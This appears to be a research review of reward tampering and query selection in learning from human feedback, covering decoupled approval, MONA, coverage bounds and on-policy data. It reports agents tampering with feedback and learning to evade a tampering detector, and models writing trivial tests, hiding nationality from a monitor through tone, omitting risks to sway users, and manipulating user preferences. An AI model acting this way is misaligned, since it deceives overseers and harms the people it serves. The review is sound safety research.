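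In the Unlock Door task, small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor unlocks a door to a large apple. The large apple is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the feedback the system had written.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
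|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The approval agents mostly collected apples, but moved a block if they came across one on the way. Because they maximize only the immediate rating, they had no reason to seek out chances to tamper. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than the agent with secure rewards, which had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. Its 6% is therefore a rough estimate of how often an agent moves blocks by accident.

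Most of the improvement over standard learning came from switching to approval and immediate optimization. Decoupling then reduced tampering from 18% to 6% for policy gradients, while repeated runs differed by less than 3 percentage points. Return rose from 13.4 to 13.7, but this gain is too small to be meaningful because returns varied by up to 1 point. Each result averages only two random seeds, except for standard learning, which used three seeds and had tampering rates that varied by 20 percentage points.

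The approver in these experiments was a neural network, not a person. It was taken from the agent that had already learned the task with secure rewards. Its long-term judgements were accurate, and the agent being trained could corrupt its ratings but not the judgements behind them. The network was not set up to penalize tampering, so the agents did not avoid the blocks merely because of a penalty for tampering.

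Penalizing tampering directly was less successful. The researchers trained a detector on examples of tampering, and it caught every case in a separate standard agent. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. It tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

In another task, Seek-Avoid, the approver had learned to avoid tampering. All the approval agents tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, compared with 68% for the standard agent. Decoupling is therefore most useful when the supervisor can't recognize tampering and the agent encounters opportunities to tamper during its normal work.

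### What decoupled questions cost

Supervisors have to rate actions whose results they never see. To rate a robot's opening a cupboard, for example, they have to imagine whether the dishes would fall out. They must also predict how useful the action would be given what the agent will do later, and the answer changes as the agent learns. An action that sets up a difficult manoeuvre is valuable only if the agent can perform the manoeuvre. The approver in the experiments assumed the agent would act roughly optimally from then on, which Uesato and colleagues say is not quite the right standard.

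People would probably find it easier to judge large actions, such as "go to the kitchen", than individual motor commands. But a large action can include an entire act of tampering, which makes decoupling more important.

Corruption also adds noise, even when it cancels on average. In the button example with $p = 0.5$, the average update is −0.25, but the standard deviation of a single update is about 3.7. A simple learner needs to average about 220 updates before the noise is as small as the signal, compared with one update if the button doesn't affect the ratings. A bonus of 100 would raise that number to about 20,000. Practical algorithms can reduce this noise but not eliminate it.

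The agents in REALab trained for roughly 100 million steps and received a rating at every step. A person giving one rating per second without stopping would need more than three years to provide that many. Other researchers have taught agents simple games from less than 15 minutes of human approval, so the method might need far fewer ratings, but the experiments don't test this. A decoupled system could also train a model to predict approval, as Christiano and colleagues' system does with reward, although self-aggrandizing actions could then bias the model.

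### MONA: far-sighted ratings without far-sighted optimization

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply part of the same idea to language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent maximizes only

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent gets no credit for rewards that arrive later, so it has no incentive from training to prepare a trick now that will pay off in a future step. Decoupled approval also optimizes one step at a time, but MONA doesn't draw a separate query. The overseer rates the action that the agent actually takes.

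One experiment resembles the problem of an agent that picks its own questions. A language model writes test cases for a programming problem, then writes code and runs it against those tests. An evaluator rewards correct tests but doesn't check whether they cover the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the first step also gets credit for how well the code does in the second. The model trained this way learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA model received the same rewards, but its first step got no credit for the score in the second. It scored lower on its own tests and higher on a separate set of good ones, averaged over ten random seeds.

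In another experiment, a model summarizes a loan application and then decides whether to approve it from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that the applicant's nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for some applicants than others. The MONA model achieved roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

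MONA and decoupling protect against different kinds of tampering. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. The agent can therefore still gain from an action that immediately distorts that action's own rating. The ordinary approval agents in REALab similarly combined immediate optimization with far-sighted ratings, and the policy-gradient version still tampered in 18% of episodes. Decoupling removes much of this remaining incentive, as long as the distortion affects all queries alike.

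MONA's protection also depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. The overseer may use predictions, research or the agent's explanation, but should not check what the action led to. Farquhar and colleagues tested breaking this rule by passing each loan summary to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and rating the summary by how well the decision scored. The summary-writing model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the fixed copy responded to tone. Keeping the second model fixed didn't prevent this, since each summary was still rewarded for the decision it produced.

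An overseer who rates actions without seeing their outcomes can miss obvious mistakes. In the discussion of Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post about the *MONA* paper, one reply to a question about agents that operate a computer recommends letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, to catch errors such as clicking on the wrong link. This would make the overseer's job easier than under decoupled approval, but an action could then influence its own rating by changing what the overseer sees.

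MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes listed the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. A designer can limit the damage by making the steps smaller, but it is hard to know how small they need to be for a very capable agent. The agent also can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move that experts at first took for a mistake, played by the Go program AlphaGo. For this reason, they advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA and presented it as preparation for more capable ones.

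Later work has focused on where the approval comes from. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists MONA among the ways to deal with deception by language-model agents. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines the third environment from the MONA paper, a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In data released with the original paper, ordinary learning led to cheating in 91.5% of episodes, while MONA with perfect approval never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

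Heath replaced the perfect approval with ratings from two trained classifiers, one that predicted whether the agent would do the task properly and one that predicted whether it would cheat. The best agent never cheated, but it completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. An agent that fails this often has few opportunities to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether learned approval would remain safe if the agent trained long enough to become competent.

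## The cost of questions that ignore what the policy is doing

Decoupled approval draws its questions from the policy, so people mostly judge actions that the agent is likely to take. A selector that has no access to the policy may choose questions about behaviour the policy never shows and miss the behaviour the policy eventually adopts. *On-policy queries* concern behaviour that the current policy produced, while *off-policy queries* concern behaviour from any other source, such as an earlier policy, a different system or a simulator.

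### Why the optimizer finds the reward model's errors

A reward model can overrate a behaviour without doing harm as long as the policy never adopts it. But optimization pushes the policy toward whatever the model rates most highly, which tends to include the behaviours that the model overrates.

Suppose a robot can clear a table in 100 ways, and each query asks whether someone prefers one of these ways to a standard method. In truth, people are evenly split on all of them. A selector that spreads 1,000 queries evenly gets 10 answers about each way. The estimated share of people who prefer it then has a standard error (its typical distance from the true share) of

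$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10}} \approx 0.16$$

The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 87% on average. An optimizer that relies on the estimates will settle on the way of clearing the table with the highest one, although people like it no more than any other. A selector with access to the policy can direct more of its queries to the method the policy has settled on.

| How the selector spends 1,000 queries | Answers about the policy's choice | Standard error | Answers about each other way | Standard error |
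|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 10 | 0.16 | 10 | 0.16 |
| Half on the policy's choice | 500 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.22 |
| All on the policy's choice | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0 | No estimate |

A selector without access to the policy can't target its queries this way. ReQueST's reward-maximizing queries come close, because they show behaviour that an optimizer would probably adopt.

### Coverage

*Coverage* measures how well a set of queries represents what a policy does. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the policy produces behaviour $y$ in situation $x$, and $\mu(y \mid x)$ the probability that a query about $x$ shows $y$. In the definition used by Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, the queries cover the policy with constant $C$ if

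$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C$$

A smaller $C$ means better coverage. The robot always clears the table in the same way, so $\pi = 1$ for that way. Spreading the queries evenly gives $\mu = 1/100$ and $C = 100$, while using half of them on that way gives $C = 2$. With $n$ queries, the standard error in this example is $0.5\sqrt{C/n}$, so a selector with $C = 100$ needs 50 times as many queries as one with $C = 2$ to be equally accurate.

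Coverage also limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy moves. If $e(x,y)$ is the size of the error on each behaviour, then in any situation

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, e(x,y) = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, e(x,y) \le C \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, e(x,y)$$

With $C = 100$, a model with an average error of 0.01 on the behaviour in its queries could have an average error of 1 on the policy's behaviour. If the policy does something that no query could have shown, $C$ is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error.

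A designer who doesn't know which policy training will produce has to cover every possible policy, a requirement called *global coverage*. With 100 ways to clear a table, no selection rule can achieve a constant below 100. With a million possible responses to a prompt, the constant is at least a million.

The designer can instead keep the optimizer close to the behaviour in the queries. Language-model training usually subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows with the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Song and colleagues compare reinforcement learning under this penalty with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove that when both methods learn from the same fixed comparisons, DPO needs global coverage, while reinforcement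 learning with the penalty needs coverage only of policies within a limited divergence of the starting model.

The penalty leaves the choice of questions independent of the policy, but it also discourages the policy from adopting better behaviour that is far from the starting model's. A small divergence also doesn't guarantee good coverage. A policy with a divergence below 1 could give a 10% probability to a response that the starting model would produce once in 220,000 tries, so the coverage constant would be about 22,000.

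These bounds treat every behaviour separately, which is too pessimistic for a reward model that generalizes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead defines coverage by how much the relevant features vary. By that measure, off-policy queries can cover a behaviour they never show if they vary the same features and the designer knows what those features are. REGIME relies on the same idea when it chooses varied behaviour before asking for any feedback.

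### The 2017 comparison and B-Pref

Christiano and colleagues compared their full system, which kept asking questions during training, with a version that asked them all at the start. Simulated judges answered according to each task's true reward. The robotics tests used 700 answers and averaged five runs, and the Atari tests used 5,500 answers and averaged three runs. The version that asked questions only at the start performed poorly, and it produced the endless volleys in Pong.

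The early clips came from a policy with little or no training, so this result is strong evidence against relying on such clips, but it doesn't rule out all off-policy questions.

Christiano and colleagues also replaced their disagreement rule with random selection from the agent's recent clips. The disagreement rule did not consistently help and made performance worse in some tasks.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared selection rules more systematically, using a benchmark of simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. Its simulated teachers can make several kinds of mistake, such as reversing 10% of their answers or giving too much weight to the end of a clip. In ten runs on a four-legged walking task, rules that chose comparisons with uncertain outcomes did better than uniform random selection, even though the teacher more often called the two clips equally good. A rule that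 spread its queries as widely as possible across the candidates did no better than random selection and took longer to run.

The timing of queries mattered little in experiments by Lee and colleagues. With the total number fixed, asking twice or half as many at the beginning gave no large improvement over a constant rate. All of these schedules continued throughout training, unlike the early-only version from 2017.

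B-Pref drew every candidate query from the agent's own experience, both recent and old. The benchmark therefore compares ways of choosing from a pool that the policy filled, and even the rule that spread queries widely could not select behaviour missing from that pool. The tested algorithm partly compensated for this by training the agent to visit many different states before it learned any reward.

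### Language models trained on their own responses or on others'

Studies from 2025 and 2026 compare on-policy and off-policy data for language models. Most use DPO, in which the model being trained also serves as the reward model. In on-policy DPO, the model trains on comparisons between its own responses, and in off-policy DPO it usually trains on comparisons between responses from other models.

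Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three on-policy rounds, with new responses in each, and compared it with one trained for three passes over fixed data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared on-policy and fixed data on three models. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, kept the algorithm and the amount of data the same and changed only where the responses came from. In all three studies, a reward model rather than people supplied the preferences.

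The table shows the change in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model judges responses against those of a reference model. The win rates are adjusted for the judge's bias towards long answers.

| Study | Model | Off-policy gain, in percentage points | On-policy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.1 | 9.5 |
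| Sun and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 12.7 | 5.6 |
| Sun and colleagues | Phi-2 | 0.2 | −1.6 |
| Li and Khashabi | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Li and Khashabi | Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 5.7 | 6.7 |

On-policy data is clearly better in only two of the six rows, both for the same model. Sun and colleagues explain the differences by how far a model's training has progressed. A model early in training benefits from varied responses that it could not yet write, while a more advanced model benefits from high-quality responses close to its own. Zephyr's results fit this explanation. After a first round of training on off-policy data, its win rate reached 23.8% with a second off-policy round and 33.3% with an on-policy one.

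The type of task matters too. With Llama-3.1, Li and Khashabi found that on-policy data did better by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding, but worse by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations, where people may prefer several different answers. A model's own responses are often similar, so comparing them may reveal little about the other answers people might prefer.

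*CroCo* (2026) reports a larger advantage for on-policy data in multilingual models. Training on preferences between its own outputs improved EuroLLM-9B in 10 of 14 settings. When the same procedure used outputs from another model, aya-3B, the gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often zero or slightly negative. *CroCo* attributes the gap to the source of the data rather than its quality, but aya-3B is smaller, so quality may still explain part of the gap.

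These studies also use "on-policy" differently. Li and Khashabi apply the term to responses from the starting model, even after training has changed the policy. In a summarization experiment, Kim and colleagues treat responses from the starting model as the *off-policy* baseline. Training on those responses stopped helping early and then made the model worse, while training on fresh responses kept improving it over five rounds. The small on-policy gains in Li and Khashabi's results are therefore weak evidence about the benefit of new responses in every round.

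Kim and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for that benefit. Each round brings the policy closer to the best one, which improves coverage and makes the next round's answers more informative. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of $\epsilon$ is

$$\text{starting model only: } \frac{C}{\epsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{fresh rounds: } \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\; C \ln\frac{R}{\epsilon}\right)$$

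where $R$ limits how far the best policy can be from the starting model. For $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 100,000 comparisons against about 3,900. The first formula is a worst-case lower bound, and the second assumes known features and bounded rewards.

The constant $C$ appears in both formulas because on-policy questions also have a coverage problem at the start. If a model almost never produces good responses, people have few chances to say they prefer them, which may be why Zephyr did better starting with other models' responses.

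### Choosing which rewards to reveal

*Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) separates choosing questions from reaching the behaviour being asked about. The agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour that contains no rewards. A selector chooses a limited number of states in which to reveal the true reward, and the agent treats all other rewards as zero. The selector can choose any state in the record, so the policy doesn't control which states are available to ask about.

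One rule chose states uniformly at random, and another favoured states that appeared often in the record. An on-policy rule revealed rewards one at a time, retrained the policy after each, and favoured states that the new policy would visit. The table gives average returns over 100 runs on two small tasks, where higher is better.

| Task and share of states with rewards | On-policy | By frequency in the record | Uniform |
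|---|---|---|---|
| CliffWalk, 10% | −392 | −1,262 | −1,157 |
| CliffWalk, 30% | −93 | −463 | −1,275 |
| TwoRooms, 10% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| TwoRooms, 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

In CliffWalk, the on-policy rule did far better because it revealed the rewards that mattered for the agent's current route. In TwoRooms, the agent has to pass through a few states that connect the rooms but seldom appear in the record. Both rules based on visits tended to miss these states, which the uniform rule was more likely to include.

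Chaudhari and colleagues also searched for the best possible sets of states. These sets included states along the best routes, nearby states from which the agent could recover after a mistake, and traps. A good policy never enters a trap, so a selector that followed only such a policy would never choose a query about one. The experiment had no human answers or reward model, so it shows where information is useful but doesn't test whether a policy could influence that information.

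### Alternating rounds

A designer can let people judge the policy's behaviour without letting the policy choose the questions. The procedure works in rounds:

1. Freeze the policy.
2. Let an independent selector sample from its behaviour, at random or by a fixed acquisition function.
3. Ask people about the sampled behaviour.
4. Retrain the reward model on all the answers so far.
5. Train the policy on the new reward model, then return to the first step.

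In the table-clearing example, the second round would show that people are evenly split on the method the policy uses most. The optimizer would then move to another method that looks good based on only a few answers, and the next round would test that one.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four such rounds on a small language model. Each round collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions, and a much larger reward model judged them in place of a human. They ran most versions eight times. After one round, long optimization pushed the true score below zero even though the learned reward looked good. Repeated rounds prevented this collapse when the policy restarted from the original model each time. The gains mostly levelled off after three rounds, and some exploitable error remained after four.

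Keeping all the earlier answers worked best. A reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first round's model, so the improvement didn't come only from more data.

Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had exploited an error. Restarting also helps separate query selection from reward optimization, because a new policy can't carry over habits that earned generous answers in earlier rounds, although the retrained reward model may still reward those habits.

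### What alternating rounds give up

Condition 1 for an uninfluenceable process requires each query to depend only on earlier answers and a random seed outside the agent's control. Alternating rounds violate this condition because their queries also depend on what the frozen policy does, so the proof that no policy can change the learned reward no longer applies.

The other three conditions can still hold, but freezing the policy doesn't guarantee them. The designer still has to keep the policy from influencing the judges, fit the reward model using only the judges' answers, and ask a fixed number of questions in every round.

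Some protection also remains against the policy's influence on the questions. If the selector samples at random, a behaviour that makes up 2% of what the policy does will make up about 2% of the questions, and the policy can't raise that share without doing it more often. The answers can't reinforce the policy while it is frozen, and the designer can ask a different group of people about the same behaviour.

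Like the current-reward agent, the policy has little incentive to influence the questions if each round trains it only to maximize the current reward estimate. If training works as intended, each policy depends only on earlier answers and random seeds, and sampling from it amounts to a complicated adaptive rule. But this protection relies on how training shaped the policy, while condition 1 would hold whatever the policy did.

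A designer can also adapt to the policy without asking new questions. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that gives old comparisons more weight if the current policy would be more likely to produce those responses. The reweighting made the reward model more accurate on the current policy's behaviour and led to a better policy.

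When a model can't fit every kind of behaviour equally well, reweighting helps it fit the relevant kinds better. But reweighting doesn't add answers, so a model with 10 answers about a way of clearing a table still has 10 to learn from, not 500. Reweighting also violates condition 3, since it makes the learned reward depend on the policy as well as on people's answers.

### How much influence to accept

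Off-policy questions leave errors in the reward model that an optimizer can exploit without planning to, because ordinary training reinforces whatever the reward model overrates. On-policy questions correct many of these errors, but they let the policy affect which behaviours people see. A harmful behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 episodes has a 61% chance of not appearing in 500 random samples.

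Asking half the questions about the policy's behaviour and taking the other half from a fixed distribution $u$ limits both problems. The combined distribution is

$$\mu = \tfrac12 \pi + \tfrac12 u$$

If half the queries are drawn from the current policy and half from $u$, the coverage constant is at most 2 for the current policy, and for any other policy it is at most twice what $u$ alone would give. The mixture therefore needs at most twice as many queries as the better of the two sources. The designer can fix the half drawn from $u$ before training, so those questions still satisfy condition 1. If a reward model trained only on the answers to those questions strongly disagrees with the full model, the designer knows to look for the policy's influence in the other half.

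Kim and colleagues prove that a carefully designed version of this mixture needs only two rounds, and that the number of comparisons doesn't depend on how well the starting model covers the best policy. The designer has to know the relevant features, and the main experiments didn't test the method. Li and Khashabi tested a simple equal mixture of on-policy and off-policy responses. With Llama-3.1, its win rate was 29.4%, compared with 27.3% and 27.9% for the two sources used alone. With Tulu, it was 20.6%, compared with 15.2% and 14.2%.

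When each round trains the policy only on the current reward estimate, a mixture of queries with a large on-policy share is probably the better choice, because experiments have repeatedly shown that unchecked errors cause harm. The case is weaker for an agent that plans across rounds, because it could behave in ways that attract favourable answers. The experiments can't show how large that risk is, because their answers came from reward models, simulated teachers or the true reward, and an agent couldn't persuade any of these as it might persuade a person.

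## How the policy's influence returns after separation

Even when the query selector has its own code and objective, the policy can still have a lot of influence over the learned reward. It may generate the behaviour shown in the queries, change the people who answer them, alter the reward without going through their answers, or finish before the selector has asked all its queries. Each of these breaks one of the four conditions for an uninfluenceable process, and each needs a different fix.

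### Queries: the selector sees only what the policy does

Suppose a robot can clear a table in three ways. Its reward model has a lot of training data on one of them and very little on the other two.

| Method | Rating people would give | Reward model's estimate | Answers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry one plate at a time | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Stack the plates | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Use a tray | 8 | 3 | 2 |

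An independent selector always queries the clip whose reward is most uncertain. It would soon find both errors if it had clips of all three methods, but it can choose only from clips of the robot at work.

A policy that maximizes the current estimate starts by stacking. The selector chooses a query about stacking, the estimate falls to 1, and the robot switches to carrying one plate at a time. From then on, every clip shows that method and every answer matches the model's prediction. The estimate for the tray stays at 3, so the robot loses three points per table for as long as it works. Questions about the policy's own behaviour tend to correct overrated methods, because the optimizer adopts them, but they don't correct underrated ones.

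If the robot carries single plates from the start, nobody asks about either error. An agent that planned across rounds would have a reason to prefer this. Suppose the selector asks a question after each of the first 10 tables, and the robot then clears 90 more without any questions. The data table compares stacking from the start, which leads to a correction after the robot clears one table, with stacking only after the questions end.

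| Plan | Total by the reward model's estimates | Total by people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Stack at once, then carry single plates | 9 + 99 × 5 = 504 | 1 + 99 × 5 = 496 |
| Carry single plates for 10 tables, then stack | 10 × 5 + 90 × 9 = 860 | 10 × 5 + 90 × 1 = 140 |

The acquisition function is the same in both rows, and its scores can't be used to detect the policy's influence. They look the same whether the pool contains only familiar clips or the reward model has nothing left to learn.

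The repair is to widen the pool, for example by training policies on randomly drawn rewards, as Schlaginhaufen and colleagues do. Suppose people have already corrected the estimate for stacking, and the model's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 3 points for the tray and 0.3 for single plates. A randomly drawn reward then ranks the tray first about a quarter of the time, and clips of it soon enter the pool. If the model understates its uncertainty about the tray, with a standard deviation of 0.5, only about one draw in 3,300 ranks the tray first. Adding behaviour from a fixed outside source doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty, but someone has to think of using a tray.

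### How a production chat model gets its comparisons

Companies that train language models on preferences often draw their questions from a pool like the robot's. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta developed 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, each version went through roughly the same cycle:

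1. Users talk to the current version, and the system logs the conversations.
2. Filters remove private or unsafe material and near-duplicates. Sampling rules then set the mix, for example by requiring at least 10% opening messages and allowing at most 3% of conversations from any one character.
3. Annotators read a conversation and compare two possible replies, or chat with the model themselves and compare two replies at each turn.
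4. Another filter removes some pairs whose replies differ in superficial ways, such as length or number of emojis.
5. The team trains reward models on the comparisons, uses them to train the next version, and deploys it.

The policy affects this pool in more ways than the robot does. Earlier versions of the policy wrote one side of every logged conversation and influenced which users stayed and what they talked about. The reward model also affects which data it is trained on. The sampling rules consider prompt difficulty, as measured by reward scores, and the reinforcement-learning stage favours prompts whose replies score low or vary widely in score. If the reward model wrongly gives every reply to a prompt a similarly high score, that prompt meets neither criterion.

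Nie and colleagues had good reason to stay close to the current policy. In a live test, training on prompts from the latest version's traffic instead of older traffic raised engagement depth (how much active users used the product) by 10.6%. Answers also go out of date quickly. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 60.8% of annotators' choices in that month's live chats, but only 50.0% to 51.3% in three later batches, about the same as guessing.

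Some of the replies annotators compared came from other models or from prompts experts wrote to produce improved versions. This widens the range of replies, but the conversations leading up to them still come largely from the policy's own traffic.

### Answers: people whom the agent has already changed

A well-chosen question is of limited use if the policy has already changed the preferences of the person answering it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* models this by including a person's current preferences in the state of the world, so the agent's actions can change them.

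In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He hates the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. His ratings total −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that maximizes the total will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. A selector that asked Bob for a rating after every step, in neutral words and on a fixed schedule, would not change this, because all his answers are sincere.

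A theorem extends this to a wider class of cases, in which a person has two possible sets of preferences, actions have predictable effects, and the change from one set to the other is permanent. If the average reward available in the long run is higher after the change than without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always cause the change. Shortening the horizon removes some of these incentives but can create others. For example, a system that looks only one step ahead will recommend clickbait, because users lose trust in it only later.

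Williams and Carroll produced a similar effect in one of their experiments with simulated users. Each user asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking, then decided and continued the conversation. Users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The models learned to leave out the risks, so more users went ahead. The first reply in effect changed the person who would rate the second. They acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, but models can learn to target even a small vulnerable minority, so a few such users might be enough to produce the effect.

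The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, although it improved the models' scores on safety tests. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data for a booking task, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of booking.

Real people's answers can change without any such training. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied 981 people who chatted with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The share who would choose an AI for talking about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%; participants could choose both. Preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people who had personal conversations but fell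 by 1.2 points among those who discussed impersonal subjects, so the passage of time probably doesn't explain the change.

In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a stranger. People may behave differently in daily life, but reward learning also relies on stated choices. An assistant that asked these people whether they wanted to talk to it more would get a different answer after a month than on the first day.

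Stopping a system from adapting to individual users may not prevent this. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports a five-day Google DeepMind study in which 992 people asked language models for advice. Several of the changes in how people interacted with AI came mainly from repeated exposure rather than personalization.

### Training directly on users' reactions

Some deployed systems learn from the people they influence. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender system trained by reinforcement learning on users' behaviour. This training increased watch time by 0.610% in live tests, compared with 0.537% for training with a reward model. The report argues that direct feedback reduces reward hacking because it reflects what users really want. Direct feedback avoids a reward model's errors, but Bob's ratings are also direct feedback, and they are the reason the system converts him.

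*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) mentions a 2025 system that learned to predict users' positive reactions. It did better in live use but was also under pressure to exploit its reward. The paper's own method predicts several separate behaviours over different periods, so designers can reward some and penalize others. This makes suspicious patterns easier to spot if the designers know which behaviours indicate harmful influence.

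A stronger fix is to get the answers from people who don't use the system. Williams and Carroll note that a model usually has no information about the individual annotators who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most of them share. But these judges can't know everything a particular user wants, and judges with no previous exposure are becoming harder to find. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that about a quarter of people already use AI for emotional support.

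*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* considers two objectives that try to remove the problem from the agent's goal:

- **Natural shifts.** The agent scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that point if the system had done nothing. As with a default policy, nobody can observe those preferences directly. The objective also gives no credit for helping people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone.
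- **Unambiguous desirability.** The agent may follow a policy only if every set of preferences the person could come to hold rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes this test.

Respondents whom the policy has changed are a separate problem from respondents who were already biased. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how training on preferences can strengthen a model's tendency to endorse users' false beliefs. If the respondents favoured agreement before encountering the model, the learned reward may be uninfluenceable but wrong, as it is when a fixed query rule always consults the fool.

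### Learned reward: shared weights and joint training

The third condition requires the learned reward to depend only on people's answers. It fails if the policy and the reward model share a neural network, because training the policy then changes the learned reward without any new answers.

Sharing a network between the policy and the selector is less direct, since it changes the questions first. Let $\theta$ be the shared weights, $s(q;\theta)$ the selector's score for question $q$, and $g$ the direction in which reward training moves the weights. A small training step of size $\alpha$ changes the difference between two questions' scores by about

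$$\alpha\, g \cdot \nabla_\theta \big[s(q_1;\theta) - s(q_2;\theta)\big]$$

This is zero only if reward training happens to leave that difference unchanged. The change is a side effect of training, and it does not necessarily favour questions whose answers would increase the policy's reward.

Joint training can supply that bias, even if the two parts have separate parameters. Suppose the child's parents are certain to disagree, and a selector asks the mother with probability $p$. The expected reward is $10p + (1-p)$. If training credits the selector with this reward, the gradient with respect to the log-odds of asking the mother is $9p(1-p)$, which is positive for any $p$ between 0 and 1. Adding an information score doesn't help, because asking either parent scores zero. If the designer gives the reward any positive weight, however small, the selector will gradually learn to ask the mother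 every time.

Designers still have practical reasons to train the parts together. *CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that answers factual questions by searching for evidence and can request advice. The same model acts as both agent and critic. Liu and colleagues compared three training schedules on one question-answering benchmark, each starting from the same model, which scored 67.7.

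| What the training updates | Score after five rounds |
|---|---|
| Only the critic | 71.3 |
| Only the agent | 83.6 |
| Agent and critic in turn | 86.6 |

Agents from the last three rounds also did best with the critic from the same round. As an agent improves, it makes different mistakes, and an older critic is less suited to them.

Giving the selector its own weights and no credit for the reward would remove its most direct links to the policy. Designers can then update the selector between rounds using only people's answers. They can also restrict it to questions that people wrote in advance, as Du and colleagues do, which limits the damage a badly trained selector can do. But a selector updated this way may adapt more slowly to the policy's new mistakes, and designers can reconnect it to the policy when they decide which version to keep.

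### Keeping whatever scores highest

Suppose a designer tries ten acquisition functions on the child whose parents disagree. None of them uses reward, and each is equally likely to lead the child to ask either parent. The designer measures the child's reward under each function and keeps the function with the highest. The chance that at least one function leads the child to ask the mother is $1 - (1/2)^{10}$, or 99.9%, so the child almost certainly becomes a banker. The designer's choice rigs the process, even though the acquisition functions don't use reward and the child isn't trying to rig it.

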